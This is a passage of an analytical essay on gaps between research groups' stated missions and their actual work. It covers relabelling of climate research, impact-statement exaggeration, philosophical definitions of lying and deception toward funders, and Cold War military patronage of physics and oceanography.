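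At the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), changing the words seems to have affected the work a little more. In March 2025, managers in its research service told staff to avoid submitting agreements that contained any of more than 100 words and phrases, about a third of them related to climate. Ethan Roberts, a technician and union president at one of the service's laboratories, described how a study of weather and soybean disease might adapt. The scientists could write that the disease behaves a certain way under certain conditions, instead of writing that those conditions cause the behaviour. He called this "just changing the focus". The same experiment could support either sentence, but a group that has promised to study the disease may choose its next experiment to learn more about the disease, in which case the new wording will have changed the research.

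The list also included "runoff", "water quality" and "ethanol". With so many ordinary terms ruled out, a soil scientist may struggle to describe a project accurately without using one of them.

Avoiding notice also restricted researchers' work. In early 2025 Scientific American reported that some researchers in climate and health had paused hiring on their grants and that others were turning down invitations to speak. One worried about accidentally using forbidden language in a talk. These researchers had kept their money but could not use it freely or discuss their findings, so the gap protected their grants better than their research.

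Grist mostly interviewed people whose work had survived. Many other USDA climate projects had avoided cancellation but were still waiting to learn whether they would get money. Roberts credited clever wording with keeping scientists at work, but added that nobody was "going around hunting these people down", at least not yet. Bloomberg Government's *White House Plan to Vet Grants Puts Climate Science in Jeopardy* (2026) describes a proposal from late May that could change this by giving agencies more power to align their grants with White House priorities. The climate law specialist Michael Gerrard said it would provide "a grab bag of rationales" for cancelling research. If officials start identifying climate research by its content, calling it something else will protect it much less.

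### When the label becomes a liability

One USDA project had the opposite problem. A scientist in the department's research service, who spoke to Grist anonymously for fear of retaliation, described an initiative to grow plants without soil. It had little to do with climate change but carried a climate label to satisfy the Biden administration. The initiative lost hundreds of thousands of dollars when the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, eliminated projects marked "CC", for climate change.

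Only one unnamed person has given this account. The department was also cutting major programmes at the time, so the project might have lost its money anyway. If the account is right, the label caused the loss, and an accurate description would have endangered the project only if the new administration had objected to growing plants without soil.

A liability of this kind can quickly cancel the benefit of relabelling. In the earlier example, a relabelled project that had to win two renewals finished 49% of the time, compared with 25% for an accurately described one. Now suppose that in each of the three grant periods there is a 20% chance that officials will cancel the relabelled project because of its label. Its chance of surviving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so its overall chance of finishing falls to 0.49 × 0.51, or about 25%, the same as for the accurately described project.

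Ford's team could change a line because its proposal was still under review. A project with an established label is harder to rename, and political overseers can search old descriptions long after the people who wanted that wording have left. Minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee analysed 32,198 NSF grants with start dates between January 2021 and April 2024, and concluded that the agency had increasingly funded research with a political slant. If researchers had added a fashionable sentence to please one set of officials, other officials could judge them by it.

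Some relabelling lasts without doing harm. Austin Becker, who studies how ports can withstand storms and flooding, replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and has kept the phrase ever since. It describes his research accurately, so he could use it under administrations with opposite views. The soil-free project was presented as serving a purpose it didn't have, so it was hard to defend when that purpose went out of favour.

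### When people begin to act on the words

Recoupling threatens the work from inside an organization, and two detailed studies show different ways in which it happens.

Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school was formally committed to accountability, the idea that administrators should hold teachers to common standards and check their results. In practice, teachers had run their classrooms largely as they saw fit. Then a new principal took the commitment seriously. She monitored classrooms and enforced rules that her predecessors had not, and the old arrangement broke down.

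The teachers had supported accountability in principle, but living under it left them unsure what was expected of them and whether their established methods still counted as good teaching. Hallett calls this "epistemic distress". They came to remember the previous order as better than they had found it at the time, and they organized against the principal. Recoupling closed the gap but caused turmoil among the people whose work it was meant to improve.

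In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik describes a slower process at a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a budgeting system that was supposed to allocate money by formula. Senior officials preferred their own judgement, so they went on deciding budgets as before and kept the system for show. The agency still needed convincing calculations, so it hired specialists to produce them. These specialists believed in the method. As they grew more numerous and rose into positions of authority, the agency began to allocate money by formula, as it had long claimed to do.

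Tilcsik's case should worry a research group more, because the pretence ended without any outsider having to discover it. The officials had recruited the people who later ended it. A laboratory that advertises for students to work on drought-resistant wheat will attract students who care about drought. Some will be content to study roots, but others will ask why the laboratory does so little work on wheat, and in ten years one of them may be running it. A new director hired on the basis of the mission statement could end the pretence sooner, as Hallett's principal did.

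Neither study involved a research laboratory, and each covered a single organization, so they can't show how often recoupling occurs. They do identify whom to watch, so an investigator can ask whether those who write the proposals and reports also have authority over the work, and whether recent recruits know how the group actually spends its time.

Recoupling may have done some good if the school's teaching was poor or the agency's discretion had been used for favouritism. Either way, it counts against the argument that the gap protects the work.

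### What researchers need protection from

A researcher on a slow project needs protected space as well as money. An investigator can measure that space by asking how many years remain before someone may stop the project, and which staff, equipment and funds the researcher controls until then. Like funders, employers and scientific colleagues can end this protection. A university can take back a laboratory, and colleagues can refuse to publish results they think absurd.

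Most physicists once thought it would be impossible to produce a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas cooled so close to absolute zero that its atoms behave as a single quantum object. In *Cold Atoms*, Laudel and Lettkemann found that scientists who wanted to start such experiments needed university infrastructure and outside grants at the same time. In the five countries they compared, mostly professors had access to the infrastructure. Applying for grants exposed the researchers to the majority opinion of their national community.

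Wolfgang Ketterle, who later shared a Nobel Prize for this research, had unusually good conditions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His former professor gave him full control of a newly equipped laboratory and two experienced doctoral students. He also had start-up money from the university and an NSF grant, and nobody had to disguise the purpose of the work.

Bootlegging would have provided much less. It can pay for a student or some materials until the grant ends, but it doesn't give a junior researcher a laboratory or protection from sceptical colleagues. Secrecy may make colleagues more sceptical, because a group that cannot discuss an undeclared project has fewer chances to persuade anyone before it publishes. Relabelling leaves the project visible to colleagues, but its funding still ends with the grant unless the group can renew it.

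A research group with several funders can turn to another if it loses one. Dana Fisher, a professor at American University, used a grant from Norway to study US climate policy under George W. Bush. Gläser and Serrano Velarde say that multiple sources can buffer researchers from prescriptive policies, but that this is by no means inevitable, because new sources often come with their own conditions.

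Whitley, Gläser and Laudel compared how three innovations, one each in physics, biology and educational research, developed in four European countries. Giving more bodies authority over research goals did not necessarily produce more varied interests. Diversity was especially at risk when universities had less steady money and researchers depended more on grants. Funders also tended to offer projects of similar size and length, which made it harder to pursue work that departed from the scientific community's expectations. Five funders that all offer three-year grants and consult the same reviewers may therefore protect a nine-year project little better than one such funder would.

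An investigator should consider how much a group depends on grants. A group with a secure university salary, its own equipment and an unusual question may need only a modest amount of extra money, which it could get by relabelling one grant. A group that pays every salary from grants has to satisfy a funder every few years, so it has the strongest motive for decoupling but the least time before someone checks its work.

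### Poor work behind the same shield

All of this concerns whether the work survives, and a critic can object that the gap would protect a bad project as well as a good one. The critic is right about the wording, since a group with a hopeless climate model can write "extreme weather" as easily as a group with an excellent one. In Laudel's interviews, the physicists who coped best with competition were those who already had money, which is an unreliable sign that their next idea was good.

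This objection is much more damaging to bootlegging than to relabelling, provided the relabelled proposal describes the actual experiments. When Ford replaces "climate change" with "weather variability", he avoids a preference about topics, but expert reviewers can still examine his methods and reject them if they are weak. Reviewers never see a bootlegged project, so it avoids both the preference about topics and the check on quality.

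Even a funder's preference for certain topics may reflect useful information. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency had no active grants. The director of its mental health institute gave similar reasons, including the need to support risky research that might do badly in ordinary review. Members of Congress also influence the calls by requesting work on particular diseases, often after lobbying. But Myers cites earlier research that found this lobbying tends to follow both the burden of a disease and the scientific opportunities it presents. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, a congressional request and a wider call for measures against dangerous pathogens both included the virus.

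When a scientist answers a call of this kind by relabelling old work, the neglected area stays neglected. Relabelling in response to the 2025 language rules does not have that effect, because those rules did not identify any neglected research. Relabelling can therefore protect good work from such rules, but it can also obstruct a funder's sensible attempt to correct neglect.

A researcher also can't assume that what the funder wants is worse. Changing scientists' direction is expensive, but Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than offset the cost. He also warns that if changing direction is too hard, scientists could get trapped in poor lines of research that happen to attract funding. The pivot penalty is a reason to stay put, but it only compares how new work fares at different distances from the old. A modest result on an urgent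 problem could still be worth more than a celebrated result on a minor one.

Somebody who doesn't depend on the project has to judge its quality. An evaluator could show outside specialists the actual results, accurately described, and ask whether they would pay for another three years. The evaluator could also check whether the group said in advance what result would make it stop, and whether it has ever abandoned a project that the gap protected. A laboratory that tried eight ideas and dropped six has done some of the sorting that the funder could not. If a laboratory has instead kept one idea going for fifteen years under four labels, with little to show a specialist, the funder's interference would probably have helped.

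## Judging whether the funder is misled

Even when the sheltered work deserves support, the funder may have paid for it because of a false belief. Whether the researcher lied is a separate question from whether the funder was deceived, and philosophers define lying and deception differently.

### Lies, misleading truths and codes

Under the most widely accepted definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. It is still a lie if the statement turns out to be true or the listener doesn't believe it. By this definition, a biologist who promises a treatment while expecting none has lied, even if one arrives twenty years later.

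To deceive someone is to intentionally cause or sustain a false belief in them while knowing or believing that it is false. This doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. He has, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a remark like hers a palter. The plant laboratory's second wording, which mentioned both wheat and roots but not how the group would divide its time, would be a palter if the group chose it to make the foundation think that wheat came first. If the foundation drew the same conclusion because the group had written carelessly, many philosophers would say that the group had misled it without deceiving it. A group can also deceive by silence, for example by abandoning the wheat trials and letting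 the foundation assume that they are continuing.

Some untrue statements deceive nobody because both sides understand them to mean something else. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" may mean only that she doesn't want company. The servant isn't lying, as long as he believes the visitor understands the phrase that way. Likewise, a researcher who appeals to a convention needs some reason to think the funder reads the words as the researcher does.

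Forecasts are harder to classify. An applicant who writes that a study of cell membranes will lead to new drugs often has no idea whether it will. Since the applicant doesn't believe the claim is false, it isn't a lie on the usual definition. The philosopher Thomas Carson's broader definition of deception can still cover it, because he requires only that the claim is false and that the speaker doesn't believe it. On this definition, Michael deceives Gertrude if he knows nothing about a bridge but convinces her that it is safe, and it is actually dangerous. Harry Frankfurt calls this indifference to the truth of one's own statements "bullshit", which *Lying, deception, and related concepts* treats separately from lying.

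### What academics say about their own proposals

Several funders have required applicants to make forecasts of this kind. In 2009 the UK research councils introduced a section called "Pathways to Impact", in which applicants explained how people outside universities might benefit from the research. The Australian Research Council also required a short impact statement. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) examined interviews with 50 academics in the two countries about writing these statements. *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* (Kidd, Chubb and Forstenzer, 2021), which reanalysed the interviews, reports that they took place between 2012 and 2014 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. The participants came from two research-intensive universities, were mostly mid-career or later, and had written grant applications. Some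 had also reviewed impact statements.

Many academics frankly described their impact statements as "illusions", "virtually meaningless" and "made up stories". In *Impact sensationalism* (2016), Chubb and Watermeyer's own summary, one British professor says, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another would not believe such a claim but thought it would help to get the money. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* reports that the pressure was greatest in subjects with less obvious uses, such as theoretical physics and literary theory.

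Some justified this by saying that they had to do it to survive, and an Australian professor claimed that any academic who had never embellished would be in trouble with the head of department. Others blamed the questions they were asked. An Australian social scientist had seen a form on which applicants had to state what they were going to discover, and wondered whether to answer like Columbus announcing the West Indies. A few denied doing anything wrong, including an Australian lecturer who said that fitting a project into a bigger picture took imagination but was "not telling lies".

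That lecturer may have been right about some statements, since describing a possible use is different from promising one. Chubb and Watermeyer didn't count how many participants had made claims they disbelieved, and they complained that headlines about their study exaggerated its findings. They recruited participants through the two universities' research offices at a time when impact statements were new and resented. The interviews are good evidence that experienced academics felt pressure to overstate and that some gave in, but they can't show how common overstating was.

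The New Zealand interview study, which found applicants completing much of their research before requesting money for it, also covered criteria other than impact. Its 41 participants had all won grants from the country's Health Research Council, and six had served on its review committees. They tried to convince reviewers that a project was feasible, suited the council's priorities and had a team with the right credentials. Meeting these criteria made proposals more competitive, but applicants often went further than they thought sensible, removing risky experiments, choosing subjects the council would like and adding prominent names. One said that the team had done "the study that their criteria wanted", possibly not the one it would have chosen.

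Most of that is redirection, so it needn't mislead anyone. But applicants mislead the council when they present finished experiments as plans, or name a leader who will do little to run the project. The researchers interviewed only successful applicants, so they couldn't compare these tactics with those of unsuccessful ones.

Competition seems to encourage this kind of overstatement more than outright fraud. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, Meirmans expected to hear of more questionable research practices in the Netherlands, where 20–30% of applications succeeded, than in Switzerland, where 50–60% did. But of the 317 comments she analysed, 262 were about how funding shapes research, and only 27 were about sloppy work or misconduct. Her groups were too small to show that competition has no effect on misconduct. Conix and colleagues cite a survey in which 27% of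 early-career scientists and 72% of mid-career scientists admitted improper use of funds, such as spending one project's money on another. That example is a form of bootlegging, but the category could include other things.

### Four tests

A researcher's intentions are hard to establish from outside, so it may be better to start with the funder's position. Would the funder have decided differently if it had known about the gap between the stated mission and the actual research? Could it have found out easily? Has it accepted the convention that the researcher relies on? Would the researcher be willing to explain the gap to the funder's board?

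Some of the New Zealand scientists said that applicants listed a senior colleague first on a proposal even when someone junior had led the writing or would do most of the work. Listing the junior researcher first would probably have changed some funding decisions. One reviewer recalled a panel debating whether to support a strong application from a young scientist or give the $1.2 million to an established professor. Applicants also used the famous name because they expected a junior one to get less attention, and a researcher's reason for including a claim is often good evidence that it matters. It is less clear whether exaggerated impact statements change decisions. Some of Chubb and Watermeyer's participants said that impact wasn't a deciding factor when they assessed grants, while others said it was, so the same exaggeration might decide the outcome on one panel and make no difference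 on another.

The second question applies to collaborations that exist only on paper, which a Swiss humanities scholar told Meirmans were common. The funder could ask after a year to see something the partners had written together. If it never asks, it may not care much whether they collaborate, and it is partly to blame for not knowing, but that doesn't mean it has agreed to pay for a fake collaboration. Phoning the partner might not reveal the truth, since someone who has lent their name to a proposal is likely to confirm the story. Researchers have a stronger duty to be accurate about things the funder can't check at all, such as how they plan to divide their time.

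Conventions also differ between funders and change over time. A junior Dutch scientist in Meirmans's sessions assumed that "surely no one does exactly what is in the grant". One of the New Zealand scientists remembered when applicants could list their aims, never address them, and satisfy everyone by publishing something else, but said that funders now hold people to their original ideas. A researcher who learned the old convention from a supervisor could therefore mislead a funder while sincerely believing that it had agreed. A written rule that allows changes, or a history of approving reports that openly describe them, would be better evidence that the funder accepts the practice.

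The last question also applies to the large proposals that some researchers write mainly to pay for other work. A leader whose group will complete the promised project and use only spare time for its own question could explain this to the board, perhaps with some embarrassment, but few leaders would volunteer that the promised project is mostly a pretext. Imagining this explanation is useful because board members answer for the money and may not know how researchers usually write. Reluctance to explain doesn't prove deceit, since a researcher may fear, like climate scientists who avoid the word "climate", that the board would reject sound work for political reasons. That fear may excuse the concealment, but the board still doesn't know what it is funding.

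If the funder would have supported the research given an accurate account of it, the gap between the stated mission and the actual work has probably done that funder little harm. If it would have refused, and it has not accepted such gaps as a convention, the researcher has obtained money that an accurate account would not have won. In that case, the fact that the funder could easily have checked reduces sympathy for the funder more than it reduces the researcher's responsibility.

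### Does everyone know?

Many researchers would reply that nobody takes proposals literally. The philosopher Jennifer Saul considers a more extreme case, a totalitarian state where people recite slogans they don't believe to others who don't believe them either. She suggests that these may not be lies, because everyone knows that the slogans are false and that the state requires them. By her definition, people lie only if they think they are in a situation where speakers vouch for what they say. She admits that the case is tricky, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other philosophers who think a person can lie even when nobody is fooled.

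However a lie is defined, the funder would not be deceived if its readers understood the code. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, came close to saying that they did. Responding to Chubb and Watermeyer, he said that a few proposals went too far but that expert reviewers had a sharp sense of what was plausible and what was fictitious. One of the British physical scientists interviewed disagreed, saying that a proposal containing scientific fallacies would fail but one containing "impact fallacies" could get through. This seems likely, since a reviewer who can find a mistake in an equation may know no more than the applicant about how the result will affect the economy in fifteen years.

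The reaction to the study also counts against the idea that everyone knows impact statements are a ritual. The study prompted debate online, and Australia's national broadcaster ran a feature on it, which would be odd if the public had long known this.

Even if a programme officer understands the convention, other readers may not. In the focus groups that Reyes Elizondo and Kaltenbrunner analysed, a humanities researcher described large grants decided by a committee of people from related fields, who could agree on certain buzzwords because none of them worked in the applicant's own field. The committee answers to the board, the donor and, for a public agency, the taxpayers. An officer may privately discount a promised cure and still copy the sentence into an annual report, where the donor takes it at face value. People can be deceived by statements addressed to someone else, as when a person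 lies on the telephone to mislead police who are listening in. A researcher who never thought about the donor hasn't strictly deceived them, but the officer had no authority to accept the exaggeration on the donor's behalf.

A coded statement must also have a meaning that its readers know. "Madam is not at home" has a definite meaning to anyone who knows the custom. If "this research will transform cancer treatment" is code, researchers and funders should be able to say roughly what it stands for, perhaps that the work concerns a process that sometimes goes wrong in tumours. If ten experienced reviewers would interpret the sentence in ten different ways, the funder learns very little from it, however familiar it is.

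The convention puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they write plainly to reviewers who expect exaggeration. Suppose reviewers have learned to halve every promised benefit. An experienced applicant who expects to help 1,000 patients writes 2,000, and the reviewers read it as 1,000. A newcomer with an equally good project writes 1,000, and they read it as 500. The newcomer loses with an accurate proposal, even though the reviewers' correction was reasonable. An Australian academic told Chubb that people who want to do a particular project have to seek advice on how to "disguise their actual agenda". Applicants without experienced colleagues will find such advice harder to get.

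### When descriptions stop carrying information

The damage grows as more applicants exaggerate. Suppose 100 groups apply to a medical charity for 20 grants, and 20 of the groups are doing work closely connected to a treatment. If everyone describes their work accurately, the charity can give all 20 grants to those groups. If 40 of the others falsely claim the same connection and the charity can't tell, it has to choose among 60 similar proposals, and on average only about seven grants go to the work it wants. The other 40 groups, which stayed honest, get nothing, so they have a strong reason to exaggerate too. Once they do, the average falls to four, the same as if the charity chose at random.

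By then an accurate description gives applicants no advantage, because the charity can't tell it from a false one. Groups with real treatments in prospect have only a one-in-five chance of a grant, and some will decide that applying isn't worth the trouble. If half of them drop out, about two of the 20 grants will go to the work the charity wants. Economists call this adverse selection. In the used-car market, for example, buyers who can't identify the good cars offer an average price. That price drives away owners of good cars, so the cars left for sale are worse on average.

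Funders can respond by relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as publications and previous grants. One of the New Zealand reviewers thought that a panel member with about 100 preliminary applications to read would look at the summaries and CVs, and would not spend half an hour considering whether an unknown applicant had a good idea. Another had served on a committee that received 93 applications and made six awards. Panels have other reasons to value experience, but if they also value it because they distrust project descriptions, newcomers are at a further disadvantage.

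Real proposals still carry some information, though they have become more promotional. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, examined 901,717 NIH abstracts from 1985 to 2020 and found that 130 promotional adjective forms had become more frequent. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* reports that funded proposals contained more promotional words than unfunded ones at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, and in a combined sample from the NIH and NSF. Typically, only about one word in 100 was promotional.

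The advantage may be substantial. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* analyzed more than 11,000 funded and rejected biomedical applications. It found that promotional language was associated with higher odds of success, with the largest increase above 50%, after allowing for applicants' earlier publications and grants. A 50% increase in odds would turn a 20% chance of success into about 27%. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the words were misleading. The same article cites evidence that proposals with more promotional language also tend to be more novel and to lead to papers with more citations. Applicants may use stronger words because they have better ideas, in which case reviewers are right to give the wording some weight.

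None of these studies measures honesty, though, because a word such as "groundbreaking" can be accurate and a false promise can be made in sober language. Citations are also a poor measure of whether the promised benefits outside universities occurred. Those promises are probably less informative than claims about novelty, because neither the applicant nor the reviewer can check them when the funder decides.

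### Who is responsible for an impossible forecast?

A researcher can fairly reply that a funder that demands forecasts nobody can make is partly to blame for the made-up forecasts it receives. Kidd and colleagues support this reply, arguing that the impact system, as their participants experienced it, rewarded exaggeration and penalised truthfulness, and that people can pick up bad habits in such a system without deserving much blame. A funder that wanted honest answers could have asked what the applicant knew and how uncertain that knowledge was, or offered grants that require no forecast.

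The British councils did officially give applicants an honest option. They said that research quality came first, and that applicants who saw no route to impact should use the section to explain why. But the councils also expected "the vast majority" of proposals to describe a route, so an applicant might reasonably have feared that an explanation would count against them. We don't know whether it did, because there was little evidence on how much the statements affected decisions.

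UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the councils, later dropped the separate section. Watermeyer (2020), in *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?*, saw the plan to drop it as a chance for a more meaningful agreement between researchers and society. According to Kidd and colleagues, however, applicants must still address impact throughout the proposal. Dropping the section therefore removes one prompt to make things up but leaves much of the incentive to do so.

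The funder shares the blame only for answers it asked for that nobody could know. That might excuse a vague paragraph about benefits in 2040, but not a false account of who will lead the project. Even when a question is impossible to answer, a scientist can write that a discovery might help treat a disease if several later steps succeed, which is much less misleading than promising that it will. The cautious wording may lower the chance of winning, and a funder that penalizes it deserves criticism. But the rival who wrote cautiously and lost and the donor who believed the promise had no part in designing the form.

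## Checking whether the field comes to misdescribe itself

A description written for funders can also mislead researchers in the field, including those who wrote it. Historians have studied this possibility most thoroughly in Cold War America, where defence agencies were the dominant funders of physics and oceanography. They agree that the money transformed both fields but disagree about whether the scientists understood how.

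### Who was in charge of American physics?

Kaiser (2020), in the MIT lecture course *Physics in the 20th Century*, reports that US funding for basic research in physics grew about 25-fold in 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, 96% of the money for academic physics came from defence-related agencies. The government created the NSF, a civilian agency, the next year, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98%. Kaiser points out that these shares include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was civilian in name but responsible for nuclear weapons. The figures come from the historian Paul Forman's 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics*.

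A rough calculation suggests that physicists had few alternatives to defence money. For every $1 million the field had before the war, it had about $25 million by the early 1950s, and only 2% of that, or $500,000, came from outside the defence agencies. A physicist who refused defence money would have been competing for half the field's prewar funding in a much larger profession. Dependence like this can narrow research without anyone giving orders. *The Minerva Controversy; a Cautionary Tale*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, recounts the argument that federal money limited scholars' creativity not because officials censored them, but because it all came from one source, whatever channel it passed through.

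Forman thought that the money had changed physicists' aims. According to *Science on a Mission*, a history of American oceanography (Oreskes, 2021), he argued that physicists had once sought to understand the basic laws of nature but drifted towards "gadgeteering", a preoccupation with technical prowess. He also held that they continued to believe in their own autonomy throughout. That belief is easy to keep, because a physicist who chooses freely among the projects that someone will pay for may never notice which projects are missing.

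Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, disagreed. *Cold war and hot physics* (Kevles, 1990) describes a science that flourished under defence patronage and became more diverse. Particle physics grew along with subjects of direct military interest, such as microelectronics. Physicists also gained some influence over their patron, since a committee of scientists had access to the White House from 1951 and helped speed up the missile programme. Kevles insisted that physicists had "retained control of their intellectual agenda" (quoted by Oreskes), and he objected to the idea that military money had distorted physics. In his view, physics is whatever physicists do, so it has no true form to distort, and historians should study what happened rather than what might have happened.

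Kevles is right that the word "distorted" implies a standard, but physicists' own plans can serve as that standard, so no ideal physics is needed. A historian could compare the problems that leading physicists called important in 1945 with those they were working on ten years later, or examine the proposals that defence agencies turned down. Proposals with no military use should have done about as well as equally good ones with a use if physicists kept control, and worse if they lost it. In the second case, physicists should also have stopped sending such proposals after a few years. That effect is hard to detect, because a proposal that nobody writes leaves no record. Private letters might reveal some of the abandoned ideas, and physicists in countries with little military funding may have pursued others.

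The government may have supported particle physics because it wanted the physicists more than their results. That would explain the field's growth, which otherwise looks like good evidence for Kevles because armies have little use for exotic particles. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the large accelerators, and Kaiser notes that people at the time often spoke of "scientific manpower". According to *L'océan sous surveillance* (Jouvenet 2022), a French review of Oreskes's book, Chandra Mukerji similarly compared oceanographers to a reserve force that the military maintains and calls up only when needed. Scientists in that position really can choose their own topics, and are mistaken only if they think the government is paying for their curiosity.

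Some physicists worried about the effects at the time. Keith Brueckner had advised the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos and was still working for a defence research institute when he warned, in a lecture at Georgetown University, that massive support for military research was pulling people away from fundamental problems. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), he also thought the scale of the money made high school teaching less attractive.

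### Blue paint and white paint

Oceanography offers better evidence about refused projects, because Oreskes used the archives of the field's three leading research centres. Before the war the field was tiny. In 1940 the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California launched its first expedition with a grant of $10,000, and its director begged the scientists not to stay away a day longer than planned. Once submarines had made the deep ocean a battlefield, the Navy needed to know how sound travels through water of different temperatures and where the underwater mountains are. It was the field's dominant funder for decades.

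The usual story is that oceanographers "painted their projects blue", pretending that basic research they wanted to do anyway had some naval use. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, another review of the book, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions a running joke among scientists about "bluewashing" their proposals. If the story is true, oceanography is a good example of relabelling that protected research, since a generation of scientists kept both its money and its freedom. Many oceanographers remembered the period that way. In 2000 the Office of Naval Research (ONR) commissioned interviews with scientists it had funded, and most of them praised it for supporting basic research. But the interviews were done for a celebration of the office's history, so they were unlikely to produce many complaints.

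Oreskes argues that the scientists "painted their projects white", presenting military work as basic research. Her first argument is that the ONR had a legal duty to support research that served the Navy, so officials who ignored military usefulness would not have been doing their jobs. This is suggestive, but officials can interpret a duty loosely. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky concluded that the ONR did support a wide range of research in its first few years, when few people in the Navy paid attention to what its programme directors did.

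Oreskes's account of *Alvin* is more persuasive. *Alvin* is a small submersible operated by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, famous for exploring hydrothermal vents, where hot water rises through the seafloor and supports animals that live without sunlight. According to Issues in Science and Technology, most accounts say that scientists wanted the vessel to test the idea that such vents must exist. Oreskes found that the Navy paid for it to help with salvage and with a system for detecting Soviet submarines. During the planning, few scientists at Woods Hole could imagine much use for it. In 1966 it helped recover a hydrogen bomb that fell into the Mediterranean after an aircraft collision. Oceanographers could use it for basic research only after its first three years of naval missions.

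Many histories leave those three years out. Oreskes writes that they were "expunged", a word the reviewer in *Issues in Science and Technology* finds perhaps exaggerated. A writer listing *Alvin*'s scientific dives would have good reason to start later. But an account in which scientific curiosity led to the vessel gets the order of events wrong in a way that flatters scientists.

Some of Woods Hole's staff thought the Navy had too much influence. In the early 1960s a group of them decided that their director cared more about the Navy's needs than about basic science, and demanded that the trustees ask for his resignation. The trustees refused, and the rebels were soon gone. Woods Hole continued to favour projects that, in the director's words, "fit the mission profile". Jouvenet adds that, beyond their own working conditions, the rebels worried that scientists who looked only at their assigned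 tasks would miss chance discoveries and fail to understand the ocean's physics, chemistry and biology together.

The revolt is evidence against the idea that Navy money deluded everyone. It also suggests why later interviews might be too positive. After the rebels left, those who remained were presumably more comfortable with the Navy, and they trained students and later gave interviews.

Biology suffered most under Navy funding. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin* to study giant squid, and the Navy declined. Japanese scientists took the first underwater pictures of a live one in 2004, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Nobody knows whether Aldrich would have found one, but the neglect extended to sea life in general, including the harm that the Navy's own technology might do to it. Oreskes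 also argues that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s through the 1970s, but that the Navy's priorities prevented it.

Scientists had several reasons to remember themselves as more independent than they were. In the essay *Practice*, the historian M. Norton Wise describes a popular mythology in which pure research is clean and applied research is unclean, so admirers portray a great scientist as an isolated thinker with no interest in practical matters. Turner and Chubin (2020) trace the ideal of the autonomous scientist to an earlier way of funding research, in the physical chemistry of the 1930s, when the money came from university departments and other local sources and scientists could choose their own problems. Scientists kept the ideal after the war, although a distant agency with a mission now paid for their work.

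Politics made the ideal more appealing. The United States advertised its science to the world as free from government interference, while Soviet leaders boasted of planned research with practical results. Successful Soviet scientists therefore learned to describe basic research in "Communist code", according to Wolfe in *Defending Cold War Science*. This made their work sound more practical than it was. American oceanographers, if Oreskes is right, did the opposite. An investigator can start by asking what a field's members are proud of, since this may show which way their description of the field is likely to be wrong.

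### What the Navy's money discovered

A funder's influence can also improve research. Navy sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, a layer where water cools quickly with depth, which affects how sound travels. Their problem drew the attention of the oceanographer Henry Stommel to this layer, which earlier students of deep currents had ignored. He and the physicist Arnold Arons later explained how density differences and the Earth's rotation drive currents in the deep ocean. Senior scientists cite their theory as a model of Navy-supported basic research. Oreskes agrees that it was a major advance, but concludes that the practical problem came first and led to the theory.

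The discoveries made with *Alvin* required two kinds of funder. According to Science News, the Navy paid for a vessel that scientists had hardly wanted, and the most startling finds came after other agencies began paying to use it. The vessel might not have existed if the Navy had been less generous, but it might have led to much less biology with the Navy as its only customer.

Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, is harder to assess. Oreskes (2015), in *The Hoax of Climate Change Denial*, credits naval research on detecting submarines with key work behind the theory. Her later book emphasizes the delay that naval secrecy caused. Harry Hess, the Princeton geologist who developed the idea that the seafloor spreads, tried and failed to get important data declassified, and other scientists had to blur their maps of the seafloor before showing them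 to colleagues without clearance. The publicity for her 2025 lecture, as reprinted by Milsom, goes further and says that the major pieces of the theory were in place by the 1930s. The Navy may well have paid for the evidence and then slowed its use. Oreskes concedes that nobody can prove scientists would have made an advance sooner in other circumstances.

Military funding also did not always produce the answers officials wanted. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010) introduces a set of historical essays. One describes a military-funded project that interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and found the Soviet system more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Another follows game theory from the study of war into peace studies and evolutionary biology. These cases show that a patron who chooses the question may still get an unwelcome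 answer. They are less relevant to the squid case, where the patron chose not to ask.

Critics have found limits in the argument about oceanography as well. Jouvenet finds the archival evidence convincing but is a little uneasy about drawing such broad conclusions from so few research centres. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology wanted to hear more of the Navy's side. Wolfe had already complained that histories that follow military money leave out vast areas of science the military did not care about. Oreskes acknowledges that she didn't compare the Navy with other patrons, which is probably the most serious gap. Every funder refuses proposals, and a civilian agency might have turned down the squid study too, so a historian would need to know how civilian agencies treated similar proposals before blaming the Navy for neglecting biology.

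Another objection is that research can be both basic and military. A study of deep currents can be both if the scientist wants to understand the ocean and the Navy wants to hide submarines in it. A scientist who called such a study basic research was telling the truth, so some descriptions of military work as basic research may have been selective emphasis. They became misleading when scientists added that the Navy's interests had made no difference to what they studied.

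### When researchers are wrong about themselves

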